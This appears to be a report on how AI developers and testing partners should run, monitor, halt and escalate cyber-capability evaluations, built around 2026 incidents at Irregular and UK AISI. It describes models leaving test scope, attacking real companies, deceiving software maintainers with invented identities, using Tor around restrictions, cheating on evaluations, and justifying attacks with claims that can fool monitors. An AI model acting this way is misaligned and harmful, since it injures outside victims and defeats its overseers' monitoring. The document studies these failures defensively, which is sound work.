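Irregular typically delivers its results in about 48 to 72 hours, and it often varies the parameters within a job to cover different threats. Requiring both companies to approve every variation by hand would be unworkable. If the partner made three changes and waited four hours each time for the developer to reply, the waiting would take up 12 hours, which is a quarter of a 48-hour test or a sixth of a 72-hour one.

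Most of the checks don't need that much time. A script can try to connect from every machine and look up every name in minutes, and stop the run from starting if it finds a problem. The organisations can also approve a range of settings in advance, such as any run length up to 60 hours, so only changes outside the range need new approval. This fits the October practices, which allow one risk assessment to cover several runs, according to National Law Review.

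The developer can remove much of the remaining delay by having someone on duty to answer questions. The developer is also usually the one that wants the results quickly, so it shouldn't expect the partner to make up the time that the checks take.

Probing the sandbox is harder to schedule because it requires the model itself, which the partner may not receive until the job begins, and because Anthropic wants the probing to be lengthy. The developer could provide the model a few days earlier, or the partner could probe the sandbox with an older model, which would be a weaker check. If neither is possible, postponing the delivery date seems better than testing an unfamiliar model in a sandbox that nobody has tried to break.

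The deadline is a much weaker excuse for the 2026 faults. A quick script would probably have found the direct connection and the matching domain, and reading the prompt would have shown that it stated no scope. Irregular still treats the schedule as fixed, promising new protocols "while meeting the constraints of the testing process".

Irregular also promised to publish its best practices. On 4 August, OpenAI reported that Irregular was developing a white paper on containment and secure hacking tests, and that OpenAI would take part. Ten days later, Irregular said the paper would discuss standards for internet access and how it sets up evaluations. By early December 2026, there was no sign that Irregular had published the paper, although it had published its research on GLM-5.3 by the end of October.

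Several competing customers may need a long time to agree. But Irregular said it would explain its new set-up practices in the white paper, so outsiders still can't tell whether a customer now has to test the network before Irregular starts a run.

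## Monitoring the test and stopping it

A network check on Monday afternoon shows only that the test was closed at that moment. The model then works for hours, collecting passwords and changing the machines around it, so someone has to watch it and be able to stop it.

### Who watches what

Transcripts, network traffic and the requests that reach the model can all reveal a problem during a run. In the invented 60-hour test, the two organisations could divide the watching like this, with D for the developer and P for the partner:

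| Record | Who can see it | Who watches it during the runs | Who answers for a failed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | P, and D unless it has agreed not to store them | P: analysts on shift | P: shift lead |
| Network traffic | P | P: network engineer on duty | P: infrastructure lead |
| Requests to the model | D | D: duty officer | D: security lead |

The last column is easy to forget because a broken monitor and a problem-free test both produce no alerts. Each monitor should send a regular signal that it is working, and the harness should pause the runs if the signal stops. An analyst can also trigger a harmless test alarm at the start of each shift. Whoever is responsible for a failed monitor needs the authority to keep the runs paused until it works again.

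Confidentiality may limit who can read a transcript. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the terms that UK AISI and Anthropic agreed for investigating the institute's July incident. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive details. The same arrangement could work during a test if someone with full access is always on duty.

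In the example, the London office works from 09:00 to 17:00 and the San Francisco office from 17:00 to 01:00 London time, so both are closed for eight hours a day. The test runs during those hours on three nights, for a total of 20 hours, or a third of its length.

The partner could fill the gap with a night shift, or pause every run at 01:00 and continue at 09:00. With the pauses, the test would end on Friday at 13:00 instead of Thursday at 05:00. The simulated targets are due to shut down on Friday, so someone would have to approve keeping them running longer. An engineer on call at home is a weaker substitute for a night shift, because she has to wake up, log in and make sense of several hundred turns before she can judge an alarm. Weekends need the same cover, and a test that starts on a Friday evening may need more of it than either company has planned.

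### Why a later review is not monitoring

Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that its efforts to monitor its models had largely overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Reviewing transcripts later can find a breach but can't stop it. The harmful software package from the Irregular tests was available for only about an hour, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), but it still reached all 15 outside systems. Reviewing a larger sample of transcripts wouldn't have solved the problem, because even someone who read all of them the next morning would have been too late.

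*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) proposes that testers preserve enough network data and transcripts during a run to identify a breach of scope promptly. Prompt identification also requires a person or a program to read those records while the model is working.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids waiting for a human decision, which would be especially slow at night. Anthropic also requires a partner to give its own live monitor the test's scope and to have it cover the model's reasoning, actions and network activity.

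Reviews after the test still help find what the live monitor missed. They need their own owner, who should read some runs that raised no alarm as well as those that did.

### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

UK AISI started the test on Saturday, 25 July 2026, to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network for measuring hacking skill. Seven models attempted the ranges in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

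The developers' classifiers were off, and the institute deliberately gave the models internet access, partly so that they could download tools. OpenAI reported that the prompt didn't specify which uses of the internet were allowed.

In 10 of the runs, models took 19 actions outside the scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

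The alert on the morning of Tuesday 28 July was about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the model's activity within minutes. Within the hour, UK AISI had declared an incident, ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. Later that day it cut off all users' access to the models it had been testing and briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

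An hour is a quick response, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alarm came from general monitoring of the institute's systems, and UK AISI acknowledges that a monitor built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Detection also involved some luck, because the model used Tor to get around restrictions on the site where it was trying to place the code. If it had used only ordinary web connections, which the test allowed, it might never have set off the alarm.

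The most serious run lasted about 34.5 hours, according to a timeline from the institute's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduced. A run that long must continue through at least one night. The timeline also shows that an outsider publicly warned about the harmful code before the run ended. That person presumably couldn't tell whose test it was, so the warning went to the software project rather than to anyone who could stop the model. UK AISI doesn't say in its post who, if anyone, was watching the test over the weekend.

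Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. UK AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Four days before the test began, UK AISI had reported in a post that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This was a reason to expect models to look for approaches that their testers hadn't intended, although cheating on a task is much less serious than deceiving a stranger.

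Another possible warning sign is that a model can't reach its target or concludes that the task is impossible. In several runs, an error in the prompt led the model to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without leaving the scope. Models in the Irregular tests also turned to outside systems after losing their targets. A monitor could alert the shift lead in either case, but it wouldn't catch everything, because some of the models at UK AISI left the scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

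UK AISI's post credits its security team with the detection and its evaluation team with the first review. It doesn't identify the person or role that ordered the stop, so other testers can't learn from it how the institute had assigned that authority. By October, UK AISI had begun monitoring its evaluations as they run.

### Why most alarms may be false

A live monitor will also flag runs in which nothing is wrong. Suppose a monitor had caught all six affected runs in Anthropic's July search and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 141,000. The 1% is an invented figure. The monitor would have raised 1,410 false alarms and six real ones:

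6 ÷ (6 + 1,410) ≈ 0.0042, or about 0.4%.

Only one flag in 236 would have been real, even though the monitor correctly classified about 99% of the harmless runs. This is the base-rate problem, in which even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones when the event is rare enough.

The same monitor would have given a very different result at UK AISI, where 10 of the 122 runs left the scope.

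| | Anthropic's July search | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 141,006 | 122 |
| Affected runs | 6 | 10 |
| False alarms at 1% | 1,410 | About 1 |
| Share of flags that are real | About 0.4% | About 90% |

False alarms in earlier tests are a poor reason to dismiss a later flag. Nobody knows beforehand how common real problems will be in a new test, and they may be much more common with a new model, an open network or a harder task. An analyst who had learned from hundreds of false alarms to dismiss flags quickly would have been wrong about nearly every flag in the UK AISI test.

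The 1% false-alarm rate also has to apply to whole runs. If a monitor judges each action separately and wrongly flags 1% of them, a run with 300 actions has about a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. To keep the rate at 1% per run, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 30,000. That standard is hard to meet in a hacking test because, as Irregular explained, existing tools flag most of the permitted actions too.

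Suppose a partner performs 5,000 runs in 60 hours. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms, or one every 72 minutes on average. If each takes 15 minutes to judge, the total is 12.5 hours, which one analyst on each shift could manage.

But the alarms may not arrive evenly. Irregular's incidents usually happened late in a run, and many runs may reach that stage at about the same time. If all 50 alarms came within six hours, the partner would need three analysts to keep up. It could keep the extra two on call and let the harness pause flagged runs until an analyst is free.

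Reviewers can't realistically read every run instead of only the flagged ones. UK AISI's 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages, according to *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by the security vendor NSFOCUS. At ten seconds per message, one person would need about 590 hours to read them. Irregular still considers manual review necessary, though insufficient, and is expanding it.

Boredom may be a bigger problem than workload. At the rate in Anthropic's search, the analysts in this example would see a real breach about once in five tests, after more than 200 false alarms. If a second automated check dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept every real breach, about 8% of the remaining flags would be real. But the check might also dismiss real breaches, particularly if it relied on the model's own account of its actions.

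### Who may dismiss a flag

A model's written reasoning can be misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues studied this by resuming the most serious UK AISI run in a simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that its target was a real person outside the test. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually recognised that the attack would harm a real person.

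The model often justified its actions by claiming, on poor evidence, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. A monitor that accepts this claim will not flag the actions. For this reason, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, the monitor that Anthropic used to review transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's own incident.

Monitoring for explicit reasoning about harm would also miss many attacks. In the simulations, such reasoning appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model, so this monitoring would have missed at least 43% of each model's attacks.

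Analysts should therefore be allowed to dismiss a flag only on evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as a traffic log confirming that the address belongs to the test network. They shouldn't be able to dismiss one because the model believed that the company was fictional, since the Irregular models wrote much the same thing while attacking real companies.

Who can dismiss a flag should depend on what raised it. If the flag was raised by a suspicious command inside the sandbox, the shift lead could dismiss it on her own. A connection to an unapproved outside address is more serious, so the harness should end the run at once, and the shift lead should need the agreement of the developer's duty officer to dismiss the flag. The partner's test lead has to deliver the results on time, so he or she shouldn't be able to dismiss any flags.

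Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissals after its reviewers made mistakes with training environments. A developer and a partner could have a second person reread ten dismissed flags from each shift. If that person disagrees with even one dismissal, the shift lead should have someone reread the rest.

### Who can stop the test

The developer and the partner should each be able to stop the test without the other's agreement. They see different records, so one may have good evidence of a breach while the other has none. Getting agreement also takes time, especially during the eight hours each night in the invented example when one side might have to wake the other.

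Suppose each organisation would recognise 80% of real breaches and would wrongly stop 2% of the tests that had none. If they judge independently, the two possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Breaches stopped | Sound tests stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Either can stop alone | 96% | About 4% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 0.04% |

The inputs are invented. In practice the difference would be smaller, because the two organisations share some records and will make some of the same mistakes. But requiring both to agree before stopping the test would still let more breaches continue, and outsiders would bear most of the harm.

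A developer could stop a test because it is producing an embarrassing score. The partner can't prevent this, because the developer controls access to the model. But the contract can make it harder to hide by requiring a written reason for every stop and letting the partner publish that the developer ended the test. Restarting is a separate decision, so neither organisation gains the right to restart a test by stopping it.

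If a partner loses money or risks its next contract whenever it stops a test, its analysts will learn to wait for more evidence before stopping one. The developer should therefore agree to pay for time lost to any stop made in good faith, even if the stop proves mistaken.

People also need to know how much to stop:

| What they stop | What ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| One run | One model's current attempt | Other runs with the same fault |
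| The whole test | Every run in that test | Other tests that use the same network |
| Access to the model | All of the partner's work with that model | Programs that the model has already started; other developers' models |

Stopping one run is enough if the problem is confined to that run. If the problem could affect other runs, as an open network could, the person who finds it should stop the whole test. At UK AISI, one model left public instructions and reusable accounts that later models found and used. Ending only the first model's run would have left both available to the later ones.

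Cutting off the model prevents new commands, but a program it started earlier can keep sending data, so the partner also has to isolate the test machines. Stopping the test doesn't undo what a model has already done elsewhere. A published software package stays online until someone removes it. UK AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the model had left there.

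Before the test, the developer should practise cutting off the testers' access. A 2026 report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, found no standard procedures for revoking outside testers' access to models, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Testers may therefore keep access long after they need it. In an emergency, a duty officer who doesn't know which keys belong to the test might cut off the wrong customer or leave a second key working. She can confirm which keys belong to the test by revoking them during a short trial beforehand and checking that every run stops.

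### What a false stop costs

Wrongly stopping one run usually does little harm, but even a small share of false stops can distort the result, because the monitor is most likely to stop runs in which the model tries something unusual. In a test of 5,000 runs, 50 false stops affect only 1% of the data. But if the model would have solved the hardest task in only ten runs and the monitor halts five of them, the measured success rate on that task falls by half.

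The partner should report stopped runs separately instead of counting them as failures, and repeat any that turn out to have been harmless. For doubtful flags inside the sandbox, the harness could pause the run for 15 minutes and end it if nobody answers. The partner would lose fewer good runs this way, but it has to make sure the simulated target doesn't shut down during the pause.

A false stop of the whole test is more disruptive. If it happens in the 50th hour, the developer may have to postpone a release, and the partner may have to reschedule other customers. The two companies decide how sensitive the alarm should be, and they bear this disruption themselves, while a missed breach would mostly harm other people. Both therefore have an incentive to make the alarm less sensitive than it should be, especially once the test is running late. They should set the thresholds before the first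 run, and any change that makes the alarm less sensitive during the test should need approval from both the developer's security lead and the partner's head of testing.

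## Escalating an incident across organisations

After someone stops the runs, other people still need to hear about the problem. A company whose systems the model entered has to change its passwords, and the partner's other clients may be using the same faulty network. They need different facts, some within minutes.

### From the first alarm to the public

Suppose the partner in the invented 60-hour test has a night shift. At 02:10 on Tuesday, London time, an analyst sees a connection to a real company's server while both offices are closed. The notices could go out as follows, with D for the developer and P for the partner.

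| Sender | Receiver | Deadline | Minimum content | Who acts if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: analyst | P: shift lead | 02:12 | Run, time and outside address | P: on-call test engineer |
| P: shift lead | P: incident lead; D: duty officer | 02:20 | What has stopped and what is still running | P: deputy incident lead; D: security manager |
| P: incident lead | D: incident lead | 02:40 | Declaration of an incident; outside systems reached | D: deputy incident lead |
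| P: incident lead | Other clients on the same network | 06:40 | The fault, and which of their runs it may affect | Each client's deputy |
| D: incident lead | Organisations the model entered | Wednesday, 02:40 | What the model took, changed or left behind, and when | P: incident lead |
| D: general counsel | Authorities | The earliest legal deadline | What the law requires | D: deputy general counsel |
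| D: head of external testing | The public | Two weeks after the declaration | What happened and what is still unknown | D: evaluation director |

The analyst can stop the run herself before she calls anyone. At night, a voicemail or an unread email doesn't count as notice, and a sender who gets no reply should quickly try the deputy.

Deputies make a large difference when news has to pass through several people. If each person answers on time in 90% of cases, a message that passes through four people arrives on time with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each person has an equally reliable deputy, someone answers on time at each step in 99% of cases, and the message arrives on time in about 96%. These figures are invented, and a deputy helps much less if they sleep at the same hours as the person they replace.

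The early calls will contain little analysis. In its slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a formal report to an authority from incident response, which happens in real time and involves the affected parties. It also warns against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. That concern is reasonable for formal reports, but a caller at 02:20 can say that she doesn't yet know how the model got out.

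An outsider may also be the first to notice an incident, as in the UK AISI case, where someone publicly questioned the model's code while the run was still going. The October practices from NIST and its partner agencies include channels for outside reports, according to National Law Review. A partner could register a security contact for its test machines' internet addresses, so that anyone who looks one up finds a phone number, which someone would need to answer at night as well.

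### How long the notices took in 2026

The companies have published enough dates to reconstruct part of what happened in July. The table shows calendar days from when the sender knew of a problem.

| Sender and receiver | Sender knew | Receiver heard | Gap | Developer's public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to Irregular and two victims | Friday 24 July | Monday 27 July | 3 days | 30 July |
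| Irregular to OpenAI | Monday 27 July | Wednesday 29 July | 2 days | 4 August |
| Irregular to Meta | Monday 27 July | Late July | At most 4 days | 5 August |
| Irregular to Google | Monday 27 July | Late July | At most 4 days | 18 September |
| UK AISI to OpenAI | Tuesday 28 July | Monday 3 August | 6 days | 4 August |

The dates for Meta and Google are the least certain. Irregular said it told the relevant developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) puts the notice to Google at the end of July, but it also wrongly links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach. Meta publicly confirmed the incident on Wednesday 5 August, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026).

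If Google learned of the breaches between 27 and 31 July, it took 49 to 53 days to confirm them publicly. Meta took five to nine days on the same assumption, and OpenAI took six. Google had decided that no public disclosure was necessary, so its figure doesn't measure how slowly it worked.

Most of Anthropic's three-day gap was a weekend, but it had stopped all of its own cyber tests on Thursday 23 July, as soon as it saw signs that a model might have reached the internet. It didn't tell Irregular until the following Monday, and OpenAI heard on Wednesday, six days after Anthropic stopped its tests. Two or three typical Irregular tests could have run in that time. Nobody has said whether any other developer's models ran on the open network during those six days.

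Anthropic may have wanted to confirm the breaches first, or may not have known on Thursday that the fault was in Irregular's environment. Still, if a developer has enough evidence to stop its own tests, that seems like enough to call the partner. If the suspicion is wrong, the partner loses a few hours checking its network.

UK AISI's six-day gap looks worse, especially because the institute had briefed British authorities on the first day. But it needed several days to review all 122 runs, and only one of the runs with unsanctioned actions involved an OpenAI model, so the institute may have found that run much later than 28 July. It hasn't said when it told Anthropic, whose model took the most serious actions. The dates also don't include any informal calls before the official notices.

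For the victims, the more important delay began when the model entered their systems. The organisation affected in April learned of the intrusion on 27 July at the earliest, between 88 and 117 days after it happened. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, at least six months after it happened. The opinion piece in TechRadar notes that companies typically keep logs for 90 days, so a victim's evidence may be gone before anyone notifies it. The piece also cites a case outside these partner tests in which OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach.

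Faster calls between the companies in July could have shortened these delays by only a few days, because most of the time passed before anyone knew there was something to report.

### Who should call the victim

In the Irregular case, the developer supplied the model and the partner ran the environment, so a victim could reasonably expect to hear from either. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations it knew about and was still trying to reach the third. OpenAI wrote only that affected third parties "were notified", and Google said it had made sure its three victims were aware, but neither company specified who contacted them. UK AISI, which designed and ran the test in its own case, contacted GitHub and the other affected parties itself.

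The partner is in some ways better placed to call the affected company. It can see from its network logs which addresses the traffic reached, and it may be the only organisation that knows several developers' models entered the same company's systems. Irregular said different models had attacked the same real domain. If the developers had made the calls, the domain's owner could have heard from several competing AI companies, each describing a different part of the problem.

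A developer can usually explain more of what happened, because its transcripts may show which passwords the model found and what it did with them. A large developer's name may also help, because a security manager who has never heard of a small testing firm might take its call for a scam.

For a commercial test of an unreleased model, the developer should make the first call to the victim, with a named person at the partner ready to supply the network logs. If 24 hours pass after the incident is declared and the developer hasn't confirmed that it reached the victim, the partner should call without asking permission. The partner should also tell the developer if other clients' models entered the same organisation, so that they can agree on one caller, but it doesn't have to name those clients.

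A public institute that runs its own test should call the victims itself, as UK AISI did, because it chose the test conditions and can start calling at once.

National Law Review reports that the October practices also cover third parties that weren't the final target. In the software package incident, that would include all 15 systems that installed the package. Anthropic described contacting the security company and the team that runs the public registry, but didn't mention the owners of the other systems. It may have been unable to identify them. If a developer can't identify the owners, the registry's team could publish a warning or contact the users it can identify.

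A victim needs enough detail to act on without trusting the caller:

- the addresses the traffic came from and the exact times;
- the accounts, passwords and data the model obtained;
- anything it changed, deleted or left behind;
- a way to check the caller's identity, such as a number on the developer's official website;
- what the companies don't yet know.

The times can matter legally too. If the model obtained personal data covered by European data protection law, the victim may have 72 hours to tell a regulator once it knows of the breach. If it receives only a vague warning on Friday evening, most of that time could pass by Monday morning.

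If the company doesn't respond within a day, the developer can try the company's hosting provider or the national cyber response team. TechRadar advises companies to make themselves easy for AI developers to find, which is sensible for a firm that uses AI agents. But the developer still has to find the other organisations, most of which have no reason to expect a call from an AI developer.

### When the partner has competing clients

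Irregular had about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe, and at least four large clients that compete with one another. When Anthropic called on 27 July, Irregular had to repair its network, investigate the damage and work out which other clients had used the same set-up.

Which clients the partner must warn depends on where the fault is. A fault in a shared network gateway concerns every client whose tests used it, and a badly chosen company name in a test scenario concerns every client that ran the scenario. If an engineer made a mistake in a custom environment for one client, the others may not need to hear about it.

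The partner should be required to warn another client once it has good reason to think that client's runs used the faulty component. It shouldn't wait for proof that a model misbehaved, because the other client often has the transcripts that would show this. Before sending the warning, the partner should pause all current runs that use the component.

Confidentiality makes such warnings awkward, because a developer may not want rivals to know that it is testing an unreleased model, which could reveal its release plans. But a warning can be useful without mentioning the developer or its model. The partner might write, "On 27 July, we learned that a network configuration in your May runs allowed outside connections. We have paused the configuration. Please search your transcripts for those dates." If the partner has only four clients, the reader may guess who found the fault, but closing an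 open network seems more important.

The contract should state that facts about the partner's own infrastructure are never a client's confidential information. Otherwise, when one client reports a fault, the partner's lawyers may want that client's approval before anyone warns another. The client that reported the fault could also ask the partner to confirm in writing that it has told every other affected client, without naming those clients.

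On 7 August, an Irregular spokesperson declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. Confidentiality may explain why Irregular didn't answer the press, and its refusal didn't delay the warning to Google.

The companies might prefer to publish together. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that separate announcements made a problem at one supplier look like several independent breakouts. A joint statement could have explained the common cause at once. A short delay before publication also gives victims time to fix the weaknesses the models used.

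However, a joint statement that needs everyone's consent cannot appear until the slowest company is ready. If all four developers had waited for Google, Anthropic's findings would have appeared on 18 September, 50 days later than they did. They might not have appeared even then, because Google confirmed its breaches only after journalists asked.

Early publication also helped uncover the fault. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began the search that led to Irregular. If OpenAI had waited seven weeks, Irregular's network might have stayed open for much of that time.

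The companies should agree on a publication date rather than a shared text. Each could then publish its own part on that date even if the others were not ready, and the partner could state how many clients were affected without identifying them. The October practices recommend informing the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA. The companies should not let any publication plan delay the calls to victims or other clients.

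### The right to hear about past tests

A fault may emerge long after a client has received its results and closed the project. According to the commentary in SC Media, incident clauses usually cover only the client's own test. They require notice if, for example, someone exposed the client's data or passwords, but they may not require it for a fault that the partner finds during another client's test.

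Besides the client's right to ask which past runs used a faulty configuration, the commentary proposes that the partner have a duty to notify the client of any material fault in a configuration, harness or shared service that the client's runs had used, whoever found it. With only the right to ask, a client would first need to hear of the fault from someone else.

The proposed notice would list:

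- the affected runs and their dates;
- the control that failed;
- whether there was outside network activity;
- the evidence the partner has examined, and what is still missing.

This would probably help small clients most. Anthropic could search millions of its own transcripts with its own models, but a bank that once paid for a security test may have only the final report.

The partner may object that notifying clients about tests it was paid for long ago invites lawsuits and creates work. Clients who receive notices about trivial faults could also learn to ignore them. SC Media partly addresses these concerns by limiting the duty to material faults in components that the client's runs used. Keeping quiet only postpones the legal risk, and a victim may discover the intrusion independently.

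SC Media's proposal doesn't specify how long the right should last. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time a six-month right would already have expired. One year seems a reasonable minimum, provided the partner keeps the necessary records for that long.

The client should also have a duty to report faults to the partner. In July 2026, Anthropic found the fault and told Irregular about it. A contract that required only the partner to report faults would have left Anthropic free to fix its own tests without telling Irregular. When Anthropic had a fourth incident, it needed to notify Irregular again. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that all four affected evaluations came from the same partner, so Irregular may have had to check its other clients' older runs as well.

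### Legal deadlines

Three sets of rules give AI developers a fixed time to report certain incidents to an authority.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Developers that signed its safety chapter, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
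| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the computing power used to train them | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

The EU code is the most likely of the three to cover a test that goes wrong. Its signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. For a category that includes cyberattacks, the first report is due within five days of the developer learning that its model was involved. If that category covered the Irregular incidents, Anthropic's first report would have been due on 29 July and OpenAI's on 3 August.

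Whether the code covered these incidents is debatable. A developer could argue that reading a few hundred database rows isn't a serious breach, but it would be harder to argue that about malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. The EU's AI Act, which the code is meant to help developers follow, also excludes testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A sealed test that accidentally reaches the internet doesn't clearly fit either category. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

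SB 53 probably covers none of the 2026 partner tests. As enacted, it applies to four kinds of critical safety incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
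- a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the Irregular or UK AISI tests. The model at UK AISI deceived software maintainers rather than its developer. The last category also excludes evaluations designed to bring out such deception.

The RAISE Act sets a much shorter limit of 72 hours, but since its 2026 amendments it has used largely the same definition of a reportable incident. A similar test in 2027 might therefore still go unreported in New York.

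None of these deadlines binds a company merely because it tests someone else's model. A partner can learn of an incident days before the developer does, and the EU period starts only when the developer finds out, so the contract has to set the partner's deadline. In the invented test, that deadline is 30 minutes after the alarm.

A developer can meet a short legal deadline without guessing at the cause. Under the EU code, the developer submits an initial report, then updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. This schedule largely addresses the Forum's concern about time for analysis.

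A developer can also report an incident when no rule clearly requires it. The October practices recommend that organisations voluntarily share incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA after making any mandatory reports. Google said it had notified authorities about its breaches, according to the Bloomberg report in The Business Times, but that report doesn't identify the authorities or give a date.

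### OpenAI's review of outside testing

When OpenAI announced a review of its outside testing in August, it promised "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". It planned to do this work in the following weeks and to bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other AI developers.

Outsiders can't easily tell what came of this, because the announcement included no named lead, no date for a result and no commitment to publish one. Any new rules may exist only in OpenAI's agreements with its partners. A joint standard would be more useful to a partner such as Irregular, which might otherwise have to follow four different notification procedures at once.

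The two August cases suggest that escalation rules should say whether a partner must call OpenAI when it first detects a problem in a test or only once it has linked the problem to an OpenAI model. OpenAI heard from UK AISI six days after the institute's first alarm. Calling earlier seems better, because OpenAI could search its own records while the partner was still investigating. OpenAI would have to keep someone on duty to take the call.

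## Preserving evidence held by two organisations

Early calls are useful for warning a victim, but they rarely establish what went wrong. Explaining that requires records, and neither organisation holds all the records of a shared test.

### What an investigator needs

| Evidence | What it can show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, including commands that the harness rejected | What the model did, and the reasons it gave | Partner; also the developer, unless it agreed not to store them |
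| Network logs | Which outside systems the test machines reached, and when | Partner |
| Configuration as run | Which connections were open, what the prompt said, which safeguards were off | Partner for the environment, developer for the safeguards |
| Model version | Whether the same model would do it again | Developer |
| Approvals and results of checks | Who accepted each setting, and on what basis | Whoever signed, ideally with a copy on each side |
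| Messages between the parties | What each side believed about the test | Both |
| The victim's own logs | What happened inside the victim's systems | Victim |

The messages are easy to forget because people send them by email and chat, outside the test systems. In the Irregular case, they might show whether the two companies misunderstood each other or both missed a wrong setting.

Anthropic could replay parts of its incidents because it still had the transcripts and the models. The January run involved an early checkpoint, which is a copy of a model that a developer saves during training and may later delete. A partner that tests through an API can't keep its own copy, because it never receives the model's weights. A new run can't replace the original transcript either. ExecutiveGov noted in its account of NIST's workshop that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems may respond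 differently under similar conditions.

The victim's logs are valuable because neither the model nor the two companies wrote them. The opinion piece in TechRadar recommends treating an agent's account of what it did as a claim and checking it against the log of the system that received its commands. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions after the attack on its systems, according to SC Media. Neither the developer nor the partner can order a victim to keep its logs, so whoever first contacts the victim should ask it to keep them.

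### From a hold to a chain of custody

In the invented 60-hour test, the partner's records manager has one hour from the declaration of an incident to freeze the records on both sides. Freezing them is only the start, and the developer needs a records manager too. With D for the developer and P for the partner, the work could look like this:

| Action | Owner for the partner's records | Owner for the developer's records | Time limit |
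|---|---|---|---|
| Order a hold | P: records manager | P: records manager | 1 hour after the declaration |
| Suspend automatic deletion | P: storage lead | D: storage lead | 1 hour after the declaration |
| Copy the records | P: records manager | D: records manager | 12 hours after the declaration |
| Fingerprint each file | P: records manager | D: records manager | As soon as the copy exists |
| Record every transfer | P: records manager | D: records manager | At each transfer |
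| Decide who may read the copies | P: general counsel | D: general counsel | Before anyone opens them |

The partner's infrastructure lead approved the network settings, and the developer's security lead checked them. Neither appears in the table, because the logs may contain evidence of their mistakes.

A hold is a written order not to delete or change certain records. It should name the systems and dates it covers, and it should be broad at first. After Anthropic's July report, for example, a hold on records from April onwards would not have protected the transcripts of the January incident.

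A hold instructs staff to keep evidence, but scheduled deletion continues until someone turns it off. Log storage overwrites old entries, chat programs delete old messages, and a cloud machine may be deleted when its run ends. The contract may also require deletion. SC Media lists evidence retention and destruction among the usual terms of a security test, so a partner might erase a client's records in good faith on the agreed date. The contract should provide that a hold overrides any agreed deletion date.

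The records managers should first copy whatever will be lost soonest, which usually means the memory of running machines, then their disks, the logs and finally the email. Investigators then work only on the copies.

The fingerprints are cryptographic hashes, like those in the configuration record. With SHA-256, a common method, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Each records manager should send the list of hashes to the other organisation immediately. If the partner kept the only list, it could alter a log and calculate a new hash to match.

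SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or could only say they had found no evidence of it. If the developer and the partner exchange a list of file hashes, they can later prove that the files have not changed since the exchange. A hash reveals practically nothing about a long transcript, so the partner can commit to the transcript's contents by sending its hash before negotiating who may read it.

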